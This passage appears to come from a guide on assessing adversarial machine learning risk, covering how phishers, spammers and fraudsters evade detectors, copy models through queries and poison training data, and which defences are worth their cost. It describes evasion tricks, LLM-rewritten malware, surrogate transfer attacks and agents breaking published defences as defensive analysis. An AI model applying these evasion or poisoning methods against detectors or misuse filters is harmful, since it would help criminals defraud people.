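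Raff and colleagues consider attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical against most companies, because an attacker who could steal the model could usually do something simpler and more damaging. Antivirus software is an exception, since anyone can install a copy and study it. People who examined Cylance's product found a list that it used to avoid flagging harmless programs. When they added text from that list to malicious files, the product accepted the files.

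Transfer has also worked against a commercial product. Proofpoint's spam filter left details of its assessment in the emails it processed. Outsiders used those details to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to find messages that fooled the original. In both this case and the Cylance attack, people reported the weakness to the company, so the cases show what attackers could do but not how often criminals do it.

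### What phishers actually did

Thousands of papers describe gradient-based evasion, but evidence of criminals using it is scarce. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". When they presented the work in February 2023, they said that none of these results involved adversarial examples.

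They then examined phishing pages from a security company's commercial detector, which compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The others they looked at had caused uncertainty for other reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

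| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the page or logo | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

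Some pages used more than one trick. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used several of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues asked in their talk whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Someone looking at a finished page can't be sure how it was designed. The sample also includes only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss a very good adversarial example, which would have made the detector confident that the page was safe. The study is strong evidence that simple tricks are common and useful, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

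### Costs that query counts leave out

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page, and the teams could send as many queries as they liked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page.

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
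|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries because the rules rewarded that. They relied on expert knowledge of web pages and spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how others were doing. But a criminal would probably prefer the third-place result. If each query cost one cent, the winners would have saved $2.88 compared with that competitor but finished a month later.

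The team's estimate of c should therefore include skilled labour. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He argued that calculating an adversarial example costs a criminal business little compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

The model may also be a small part of what an attacker has to beat. At Facebook, a spam post has to get through four layers, which check whether a script is posting, whether the account got its access legitimately, whether it behaves like a spammer's, and whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped the post. If each layer independently stopped half of the attempts, about 6% would get through. A spammer who learned to fool the content classifier every time would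 raise that only to 12.5%.

Evading a detector can also reduce what the attacker gains. A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person, and a blurred logo might give it away. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 people and asked which pages were genuine. Some of the pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Others were pages the researchers had altered themselves, which had fooled a detector they built.

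| Phishing page | People who recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real page that had troubled the commercial detector | 63% |
| Altered by adding typing errors | 85% |
| Altered with small images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |

Suppose a phisher's ordinary page gets past the detector 10% of the time and a disguise doubles that to 20%. The ordinary page fools both the detector and the person in 0.10 × 0.49 = 4.9% of cases. A disguise like those on the real pages raises this to 0.20 × 0.37 = 7.4%, which is much less than double. A disguise with typing errors lowers it to 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so the phisher would have done better without the disguise.

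The participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so people who are busy with something else would probably be worse at spotting it. The three alterations that people hardly noticed are more worrying, because a phisher can use them with almost no added risk of alerting the victim.

Raff and colleagues describe a similar problem with a printed patch that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. A guard might not recognise the wearer but would certainly notice the hat.

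### Cheaper attempts with AI

Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023, when making a convincing disguise took a skilled person time. Language models now do much of that work. If they cut the cost of the fraudster's attempt from $5 to $1, the break-even chance of success falls from 1.25% to 0.25%. An attempt with a 1% chance of success, which used to lose $1 on average, then earns $3 on average.

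*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes LLMalMorph, a system in which a language model rewrites the source code of a malicious program one function at a time. The new versions do the same harm but can get past antivirus engines and machine-learning classifiers. The attacker needs the source code, but not gradients or any knowledge of the detector.

Phishing detectors have a similar weakness. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, reports that both older detectors and those built only on language models perform worse on messages that a language model has rephrased. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) reports that AI-written phishing messages aimed at a particular person can get past security filters and be more convincing than messages written by people. Such messages avoid the trade-off in Yuan and colleagues' study, where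 fooling the detector sometimes made the page less convincing.

AI agents can also do the trial and error, as in the attacks investigators found in June 2026. *Living Off the LLM* cites agents that ran multi-stage network attacks for less than professional human testers would cost.

Apart from that June case, these are mostly experiments, and they don't show how much of today's fraud or phishing depends on AI. They also don't contradict the claim that real attackers rarely compute gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still repeated Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there was no concrete evidence of attackers doing so against intrusion detection. But an attacker can now produce many varied, well-written disguises with little effort, and engineering that variety was the hard part in Berlin's account. A team that dismissed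 evasion a few years ago because it took too much skill should redo the estimate with a lower c.

### Turning the gain into an estimate

The gain test indicates whether attackers are likely to come. To decide how much that matters, the team needs its own expected loss:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The defender's loss per success can be quite different from the attacker's gain. If the goods that resell for $400 cost the shop $600 to replace, then 1,000 attempts a month with a 2% chance of success cost the shop $12,000, while the fraudsters make $3,000 after paying for their attempts.

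The team will rarely know p, V and c exactly, so it should try a low and a high value for each. If the attack is profitable across the whole range, the risk is high. If it is profitable only at the values that most favour the attacker, the risk is moderate, and the team should find out which of the three most affects the result.

| System and error | Who gains | Cheapest likely method | Estimated risk |
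|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter delivers an advertisement | Spammers, on every message | Rewording | High |
| Phishing detector passes a fake login page | Phishers | A blurred or altered logo | High |
| Antivirus product passes malware | Criminals | Scrambling the file with a ready-made "packing" tool | High, because attackers can test at home |
| The shop's model accepts a stolen card | Fraudsters | Smaller orders or a nearer address | High above the break-even chance, moderate near it |
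| Phishing detector blocks a rival's website | The rival | Hostile comments on the site | Low, or moderate if the site publishes comments unchecked |
| Hospital model misreads a scan | Very few people | Changing the written record instead | Low |
| Internal model misjudges next week's staffing | Nobody outside | None | Low |

Raff and colleagues reach a similar ranking. They consider evasion the most realistic of the three attacks but argue that most organisations don't need robust training, which makes a model harder to fool. They see the greatest need among governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. Criminals often target hospitals, but they make more money from ransomware than they would from fooling a diagnostic model.

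A fairly expensive attack can still be worthwhile if the gain is large enough. In one of Raff and colleagues' cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) to get through a government tax system's face check, and obtained $77 million by issuing false invoices. For a gain of that size, an attacker could spend $10,000 on each attempt and still profit if one in 7,000 succeeded.

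The estimate also depends on what else is easy to attack. Raff and colleagues expect that as a company secures its passwords, servers and staff, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in. A team that has just closed an easier route should therefore check whether the people who used it would now gain by evading the model.

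## Choosing defences against evasion

The shop can make evasion unprofitable by making attempts less likely to succeed, making them more expensive, or reducing what the attacker gains from a success. Some of the cheapest ways to do this don't require changing the model.

### Measures outside the model

In an illustrative case, a fraudster spends $5 on each attempt, succeeds 2% of the time and resells the goods for $400, making an average profit of $3 per attempt. Any one of the measures below would turn that profit into a loss.

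| Measure | What changes for the fraudster | Average result per attempt | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second check in the warehouse stops 75% of the fraudulent orders that reach it, up from 50% | Chance of success falls to 1% | −$1 | Slower delivery |
| Every account needs its own phone number | Cost of an attempt rises to $10 | −$2 | An extra step, and less privacy |
| New customers can spend at most $200 | Prize falls to $200 | −$1 | No large first orders |

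Delaying payment also reduces what an attacker gains. Suppose the shop lets outside sellers list shoes, and a counterfeiter gets $2,000 worth of fakes past the photo model. Suppose also that the shop pays sellers 30 days after delivery and refunds buyers who complain. If buyers of 80% of the fakes complain, the counterfeiter collects only $400. However, honest sellers also have to wait a month for their money.

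If a reviewer costs $4 per order and stops 70% of the fraud they see, and a stolen order costs the shop $600, human review saves money on orders with more than about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. But a well-disguised fraudulent order gets a low fraud score, so it would never reach a reviewer who sees only high-scoring orders. The shop should also review a random sample of the orders that the model accepts. A 2% sample barely lowers the chance that any one fraudulent order succeeds, but if a campaign gets 200 disguised orders past the model, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one.

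### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even when somebody has disguised the input. Instead of minimising the loss on the training examples as they are, it minimises the loss on the worst version of each one:

Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ))

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the team expects attackers to make. Suppose fraudsters can usually find a delivery address up to 500 km closer to the cardholder's. A fraudulent $1,000 order with addresses 700 km apart scores 0.4 on the shop's model, which flags it. With addresses 200 km apart, the same order scores −0.6 and passes. Adversarial training penalises the model for the second score, so the new model will give less weight to distance or flag orders at a lower total. Either change will probably block some honest orders that used to pass.

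For a neural network, the training software searches for the worst change by following the gradient in small steps and pulling the input back whenever it leaves Δ. A ten-step search takes about eleven gradient calculations per training example instead of one.

The search for attacks has to happen during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that models trained on a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance quickly fail against new ones, and that even searching during training protects only against the kinds of attack used in the search. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models. Adversarial training suits an image model whose attackers can make only small changes. For a phishing detector, the team would have to include cropping, blurring and missing logos in Δ, and the phisher could still try a change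 outside it.

### Features that are expensive to change

A fraudster can change the value of an order for nothing, but an account with two years of paid orders takes two years to build or money to buy. If the shop's model relies more on account history, each attempt takes more time or money. Honest new customers will look more suspicious, though, because they don't have a history either.

Malware detectors have fewer such features to choose from. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that attackers can at least partly alter almost any feature of a program by adding useless code. But some changes are easy in only one direction. Ready-made tools can add sections to a program, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features that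 such an attacker would find hard to reduce, compared with several thousand features in a widely used alternative set.

A feature can also be designed so that a particular evasion technique doesn't change its value. For example, if an attacker can replace one system call with another that does the same job, the detector can count both calls together, so the total stays the same after the swap.

### Monotonic classifiers

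A classifier is monotonic if increasing a feature can never make an input look safer. This defeats attackers who can only add things. Suppose a detector for phone apps flags any app that scores at least 5:

| What the app contains | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads text messages | +4 | +4 |
| Code that sends data to an unknown server | +3 | +3 |
| Total for the original malware | 7 | 7 |
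| A calendar, a torch and a recipe list, added as a disguise | −3 | 0 |
| Total for the disguised malware | 4 | 7 |

The monotonic detector still flags the disguised app that the ordinary one passes. Such padding has worked outside the laboratory. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites researchers who got past the phishing detector then built into Chrome by adding harmless-looking features to pages.

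The disadvantage is that a legitimate app's harmless features can't offset its suspicious ones. An app that backs up text messages also scores 7, however many signs of legitimacy it has. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that making an earlier malware classifier monotonic reduced its detection rate by 13%. Despite this disadvantage, *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky, proposes a detector that watches a program run and in which further actions can never make the program look less suspicious.

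Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback with a detector called MalSets. It turns each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and, for each position in the list, keeps the largest number that any feature produced. Adding a feature can't lower these maximums, and the last stage of the model can't lower the app's score when they rise. The numbers come from a general text model, so MalSets can also use features it never saw in training. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had not appeared in the training year.

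Over a 30-month test period, the malware detector MalSets was not evaded by any of five kinds of attack, including attacks by someone with full knowledge of it. It also performed as well as the best ordinary detectors when not under attack. The attackers in these tests could only add code, so the result doesn't cover malware that removes or scrambles its suspicious parts.

### Ensembles, input checks and fast retraining

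An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. If three models each miss 10% of fraudulent orders independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. But a disguise that evades one model often evades the others, so the real improvement is smaller. Giving the models different information, such as the order itself, the customer's history and the device, helps. When their outputs differ, the system can label the order "uncertain" and pass it to a person.

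Input checks deal with simple tricks before the input reaches the model. A spam filter can replace lookalike characters with ordinary letters, and a phishing detector can check whether a page with a bank's logo comes from the bank's own domain. The shop can add together all orders sent to the same address on the same day. If the fraudster splits a $1,500 order into two $750 orders, they then count as one $1,500 order, which the model flags. This check would sometimes also stop orders from two relatives sending presents to the same person.

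Fast retraining limits how long a disguise keeps working. The fraudster needs 500 attempts to recover the $1,500 cost of the disguise, so if the shop finds it and retrains after 300, the fraudster loses $600. The team should keep old disguises in the training set, or the model may stop detecting them. Fast retraining conflicts with the advice to guard against poisoning by delaying learning from customers' data. One compromise is to retrain at once on cases that staff have confirmed and hold back the rest.

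### A guarantee within a radius

Unlike most of these defences, randomised smoothing comes with a proof that it works against small changes. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture only slightly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can change only a little.

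Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far an attacker can move the input without changing the answer:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has standard deviation σ. The model gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

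R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

No change with a total size below 0.64 can alter the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, changing 100 colour values by 16 levels out of 255 stays below that limit. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and raising every one by a single level gives a total of about 1.5. The guarantee doesn't cover that change, even though nobody would notice it.

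The team also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the team can only be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Running the model 1,000 times for one input takes a lot of compute. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version that certifies inputs nearly ten times faster.

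Noise makes the model less accurate too. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, with a model that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 1, the figures were 37% and 57%. A newer method avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. At a radius of 1, the largest such model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had guaranteed correct answers for 22.4% of ImageNet test images and was 41.0% accurate without an attack, so smoothing still gave the better result there.

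The guarantee is least useful when an attacker can easily make large changes. The shop flags a $1,500 order with addresses 1,000 km apart, which scores 1.5. For a linear model like this one, smoothing certifies the exact distance to the boundary, which is 1.5 / √5 = 0.67, with dollars and kilometres both measured in thousands. The fraudster gets the order through by using an address 800 km closer, a change of 0.8. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only changes smaller than 0.67.

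Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection for malware. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can add as many as they like, whereas someone who alters a bank's logo has to keep it recognisable.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image models that resist small changes to their input. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

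| Test and permitted change | Robust model, under attack | Robust model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total size up to 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value by up to 8 levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, each colour value by up to 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

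All four leaders use the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained model. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024.

If nobody attacks, the robust model makes more mistakes than an ordinary one. At the accuracies in the first row, a shop that sorted 10,000 product photographs would misfile 640 with the robust model and 50 with the ordinary one. Part of that difference comes from the better designs of the best ordinary models. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on the first CIFAR-10 test and 8.5 on ImageNet.

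The figures also give a rough idea of how common attacks must be before robustness pays. Assume that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors cost the same. The robust ImageNet model then makes fewer errors overall only if more than 16% of inputs are attacks:

12.2 / (12.2 + 62.1) = 0.16

The numerator is the accuracy lost on each ordinary image, and 62.1 is the accuracy gained on each attacked one. For the first CIFAR-10 test, the break-even share of attacked inputs is about 7%. Few systems are attacked that often. But if a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the ImageNet figure falls to about one input in 500, a plausible attack rate for a fraud or malware detector.

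### Testing against people who know the defence

An attacker blocked by a defence will look for a way around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. A defence tested only against older attacks may have stopped them in a way that is easy to get around. For example, some defences make a network's output change so erratically that its gradient is useless. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but an attacker can often use an approximate gradient or search by trial and error.

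Published defences have a poor record in such tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers evaded all ten detection methods in an early study, and later seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then got past all 13 defences they examined, including ensembles. The designers of nearly all 13 had run their own adaptive tests, but those tests were too weak. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites similar failures among defences for language models.

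*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. These defences weren't chosen at random, so the count doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. In the same study, AI agents attacked 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. That was in March 2025, so current models would probably do better, and a team can no longer assume that breaking a defence takes a specialist.

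Some broken defences may still be useful in practice. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks, since an attack has to work only once under favourable conditions. All 13 defences in the 2020 study were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. A defence that fails that test might still stop a fraudster who sees only "accepted" or "refused".

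A team should give its testers a full description of the defence and the access a real attacker would have, and let them design new attacks. It should count the defence as failing on an input if any attack succeeds, because two attacks that each fool the model on 40% of inputs could together fool it on as many as 80%. The testers should start again after any change to the defence.

### An ensemble for attackers who see only labels

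*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, a security workshop paper by Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (June 2026), describes a defence against an attacker who can send any input but sees only the label. The attacker has no fixed query limit but has good reason to use few queries. On the worksheet this is access grade 4, or grade 3 if the service caps queries.

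The defence first scores each feature by how much the original model depends on it and how little random noise in that feature affects the model's accuracy. It then trains ten classifiers on different selections of high-scoring features, with noise added to the training data. For each query, the system picks three of the ten at random and adds up their probabilities. The decision boundary an attacker is looking for therefore changes from one query to the next.

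The researchers compared the ensemble with the original model, a support vector machine, and also removed one part of the defence at a time.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |

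The full ensemble also took more queries to fool than the original model on 78% of inputs. Feature selection made the biggest difference, while choosing classifiers at random reduced successful attacks by only about three percentage points.

These results are promising but come from an easy test. The dataset was artificial, with 600 examples and ten features, and the researchers had not yet tried real fraud data or compared the ensemble with other robust designs. They used an existing attack that searches for a model's decision boundary, rather than one designed for an ensemble that changes its answers. An adaptive attacker could send each input several times and take the most common label. If a single label matches the ensemble's usual label 80% of the time, the majority of five matches it 94% of the time.

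Repeating queries means the attack needs about five times as many, which matters a great deal if the attacker is limited to ten a day but very little if there is no limit. The ensemble therefore fits grade 3 best, with a cap on queries. It offers much less protection at grade 5, where an attacker who has downloaded all ten classifiers can calculate their average response without sending any queries.

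Random answers also let a fraudster succeed by resubmitting an order. If the ensemble blocks a particular fraudulent order 70% of the time, a fraudster who submits it three times has a 66% chance of getting it through. The shop could use a secret key to choose the same three classifiers whenever it sees the same order, but the fraudster could change the price by a cent to trigger a new choice. It would be safer to block further attempts with the card after the first refusal until a person has checked the order.

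## Combining the answers and working through whole systems

A fraudster who resubmits an order until the shop accepts it is using query access to evade the model. Attackers often combine steps like this, so a team that has estimated the three risks separately still has to check whether one attack makes another easier.

### How one attack prepares another

An attacker can copy a model in order to fool it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave an early demonstration of this against models hosted by other companies. Their attacker sees only labels. If the target reads handwritten digits, the attacker might start with ten pictures of each digit and repeat three steps:

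1. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
3. Alter each picture in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, and add the altered pictures to the set.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds. The new pictures help the surrogate learn where the target's labels change. The attacker then uses the surrogate's parameters to calculate adversarial examples and sends them to the target.

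A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. The same method caused misclassification 96.19% of the time in a model on Amazon's service and 88.94% of the time in one on Google's. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google attacks took only 800 queries. At ten queries a day per account, that would take one account 80 days and 20 accounts four days.

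Papernot and colleagues also got past defences meant to make adversarial examples harder to calculate, because they did the calculations on the surrogate instead of the defended target. However, they had trained the target models in their own accounts and could choose every part of the input. Transfer attacks often do much worse than theirs did. Even so, a team that finds its model easy to copy should raise its estimate of evasion risk.

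A system that learns from its users gives them both query access and influence over the training data. A spammer with several accounts can click "not spam" on some messages, wait for the weekly retraining, and then send a test message to see which folder it reaches. Without the test message, the spammer would have to guess how many clicks were enough.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who combines all three attacks on a bank. The thief trains a surrogate of the bank's fraud detector, invents transfers that resemble a victim's normal ones, and submits those that the surrogate accepts. If the bank's detector accepts them too, they enter its training data as legitimate transfers. After retraining, the detector may accept larger thefts.

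The researchers took real records from two bank datasets, added artificial frauds, and simulated thefts from 30 victims. A thief who knew everything about the detector stole up to a million euros. With partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack in 55–91% of cases, but the thief still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. Filters that look for unusual training examples helped little, because the thief had designed the transfers to look normal.

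Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, had argued that poisoning a fraud detector is extremely difficult because fraudsters can't add enough transactions to matter among the huge number a payment system processes. Both findings could be right, because the simulated thief only had to change how the detector treated 30 customers, which takes far fewer transactions than changing how it treats everyone.

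To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs to influence training and then have access to the model when it is in use. If an attacker has a 20% chance of planting a backdoor and a 10% chance of later getting the trigger into an input, the attack has a 2% chance of working. Halving either figure halves the result, so the team can choose whichever step is easier to block.

One privacy attack can also strengthen another. According to *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), one form of membership inference was right 66.4% of the time on its own, and combining attacks improved the results significantly.

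Some defences block a step that several attacks share. Making extra accounts harder to get, for example, slows extraction and limits both how many training examples a spammer can add and how many disguised messages they can test. A team that counts only the effect on extraction will rank this defence too low.

### Four systems and their answers

The table applies the worksheet's grades to four systems. The figures in these cases are illustrative, except where the text names a source.

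| System | Access | Data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory's forecaster of pump failures | 0: staff only | 0: the factory's own sensors and inspections | 0: no outsider benefits |
| A bank's fraud scorer | 3: one "approve" or "decline" per payment | 2: customers' payments | 4: profit from every accepted fraud |
| A public spam filter | 3: account holders see which folder a message reaches | 2: incoming mail and users' reports | 4: profit from every campaign |
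| A language model sold through an interface | 4: paying customers see unlimited text | 4: the open web, plus contracted labelling | 4: scammers profit when the misuse filter passes their requests |

### The maintenance forecaster

The factory needs very little protection against these attacks. Its list of defences is short:

1. Ordinary server security for the model and the sensor database.
2. A fixed set of trusted cases for comparing each new version with the last, which also catches faulty sensors.
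3. A log of changes to the inspection records.

Adversarial training would be wasted here. If it lowered the forecaster's accuracy from 95% to 92%, 10,000 forecasts a year would include 300 more errors, which at $200 each would cost $60,000. Lunghi and colleagues warn that using such a defence when there is no threat can reduce accuracy needlessly.

If a contractor starts inspecting the pumps and its reports become training labels, the data grade rises to 1. A contractor on a flat fee has no reason to lie, so the list hardly changes. But if the factory then starts paying for each repair visit, the contractor can earn more by reporting healthy pumps as worn, because the model will learn to request more repairs. Checking the labels by reinspecting a random sample of pumps then moves to the top of the list.

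### The bank's fraud scorer

The bank's customers find out only whether each payment went through. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) explain in *FRAUD-RLA* why this makes the model hard to copy. Every query is an actual attempt at fraud, and the fraudster may lose the card if the payment is refused. Fraud scorers also use the card's past transactions, and sometimes the payment terminal's, which the fraudster usually can't see. Labelled data for training a surrogate is also hard to get.

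A fraudster needs about 1,550 label-only queries to copy a logistic regression with 30 features. If the bank refuses half of these test payments and blocks the card each time, the fraudster will use up about 775 cards.

Hiding the score doesn't prevent evasion. *FRAUD-RLA* describes a program that uses each acceptance or refusal to learn which payments get through, and steals money while it learns. The paper reports that the attack was effective against two fraud detection systems on three datasets.

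Suppose fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year against the bank, 2% succeed, and each success costs the bank $600. The bank loses $1.2 million a year. It then considers letting partner firms submit details of possible payments and see the model's scores. A fraudster with a stolen partner login could then test disguises without risking a card. If that raised the success rate to 6%, the yearly loss would rise to $3.6 million.

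The table shows what each defence would save after its own cost, if the bank adopted it alone.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Net saving, customers only | Net saving, partners see scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay payments to new recipients, which stops half of the successful frauds | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Wait for the dispute period to end before training on a payment | $50,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
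| Verify partners, cap their queries and return only labels, which brings the success rate back to 2% | $100,000 | −$100,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Add an ownership watermark | $50,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

Changing one answer moves the partner controls from last place to first. The watermark doesn't help in either case, because a fraudster keeps a copied model private, so the bank can never test it.

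If the bank adopts several defences, it can't add their separate savings to get the total. The partner controls alone prevent $2.4 million of losses, and the payment delay alone prevents $1.8 million. Together they prevent only $3 million, because the delay can't stop frauds that the partner controls have already prevented. After choosing its first defence, the bank should recalculate the value of the others.

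The bank could also train on artificial frauds that resemble legitimate payments. Paladini and colleagues found that this usually reduced the average theft by 32–96% when the thief had limited knowledge of the system. It also increased false alarms by 13–83%, depending on the model. For a bank that wrongly blocks 10,000 payments a year, that would mean 1,300 to 8,300 more. The bank should therefore try the payment delay first.

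### The public spam filter

A spammer with 200 accounts who clicks "not spam" on ten messages from each can add 2,000 wrong labels. If the provider learns from at most two reports per account, that falls to 400. If it also ignores accounts that are less than 60 days old or show little normal use, and only 30 of the 200 qualify, the spammer is left with 60. The provider might rank its defences like this:

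1. Limits on opening accounts and on how many reports the filter learns from per account.
2. A two-week delay before learning from reports, with trusted test messages and an earlier version to return to.
3. Checks for disguised words, and fast retraining on spam that staff have confirmed.
4. Removal of the filter's scores from delivered messages.

The poisoning defences come first because a filter that has learned to trust a spammer's wording may let through many campaigns, while a disguise usually helps one campaign until the next retraining. Checksums on incoming messages would not protect against poisoning, because they only detect later changes and the message is already harmful when it arrives.

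If the provider stops learning from users' reports and trains only on mail that its staff have labelled, the third item moves to the top and the limits on reports are no longer needed. The provider must still cap the number of training messages from any one sender, because the dictionary attack works even when every label is correct. Honest users would notice that the filter adapts more slowly to their corrections.

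### The language model

Suppose a rival would have to spend $50 million to develop the model's reasoning skills independently, but could collect ten million answers for $100,000. Even if account checks and query limits raised the price of those answers to $2 million, copying would still be much cheaper. The provider can slow a determined rival down but should expect attempts to continue. A reasonable ranking is:

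1. Customer verification, caps on each customer's combined use, and monitoring across accounts.
2. Regular tests of the misuse filter by people who know how it works.
3. Saved copies of the web data, filtering, and tests for likely triggers.

Randomised smoothing would be wasted on the prompts. Its guarantee covers small changes to an input, but a customer can rewrite the whole prompt.

If the provider lets the model run commands on customers' computers, a hidden backdoor could do far more harm, so the data defences become the top priority, together with strict limits on what the commands can do. If the provider publishes the weights instead, the extraction defences are no longer needed, and attackers can prepare their prompts on an exact copy of the model.

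### Defences that interfere with each other

Two defences that each work well alone can work badly together. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 small image models to test combinations of adversarial training, differential privacy and ownership marks. One type of mark was a watermark of 100 secret inputs with odd labels. Another was a set of slightly altered training images that lets a dataset's owner recognise models trained on it. The table gives the results for pictures of clothing.

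| Combination | What got worse | Before | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with differential privacy | Secret inputs that received the owner's odd label | 99% | 30% |
| Watermark with adversarial training | Attacked images that the model labelled correctly | 69% | 51% |
| Marked training images with adversarial training | Strength of the mark, which had to be at least 0.01 | 0.191 | 0.000 |

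Differential privacy makes it hard for the model to memorise the 100 unusual, secret examples that form its watermark. Szyller and Asokan restored most of the watermark by training on those examples without the privacy protection, though they questioned whether the resulting model still counted as private. A similar change didn't solve the problem with adversarial training.

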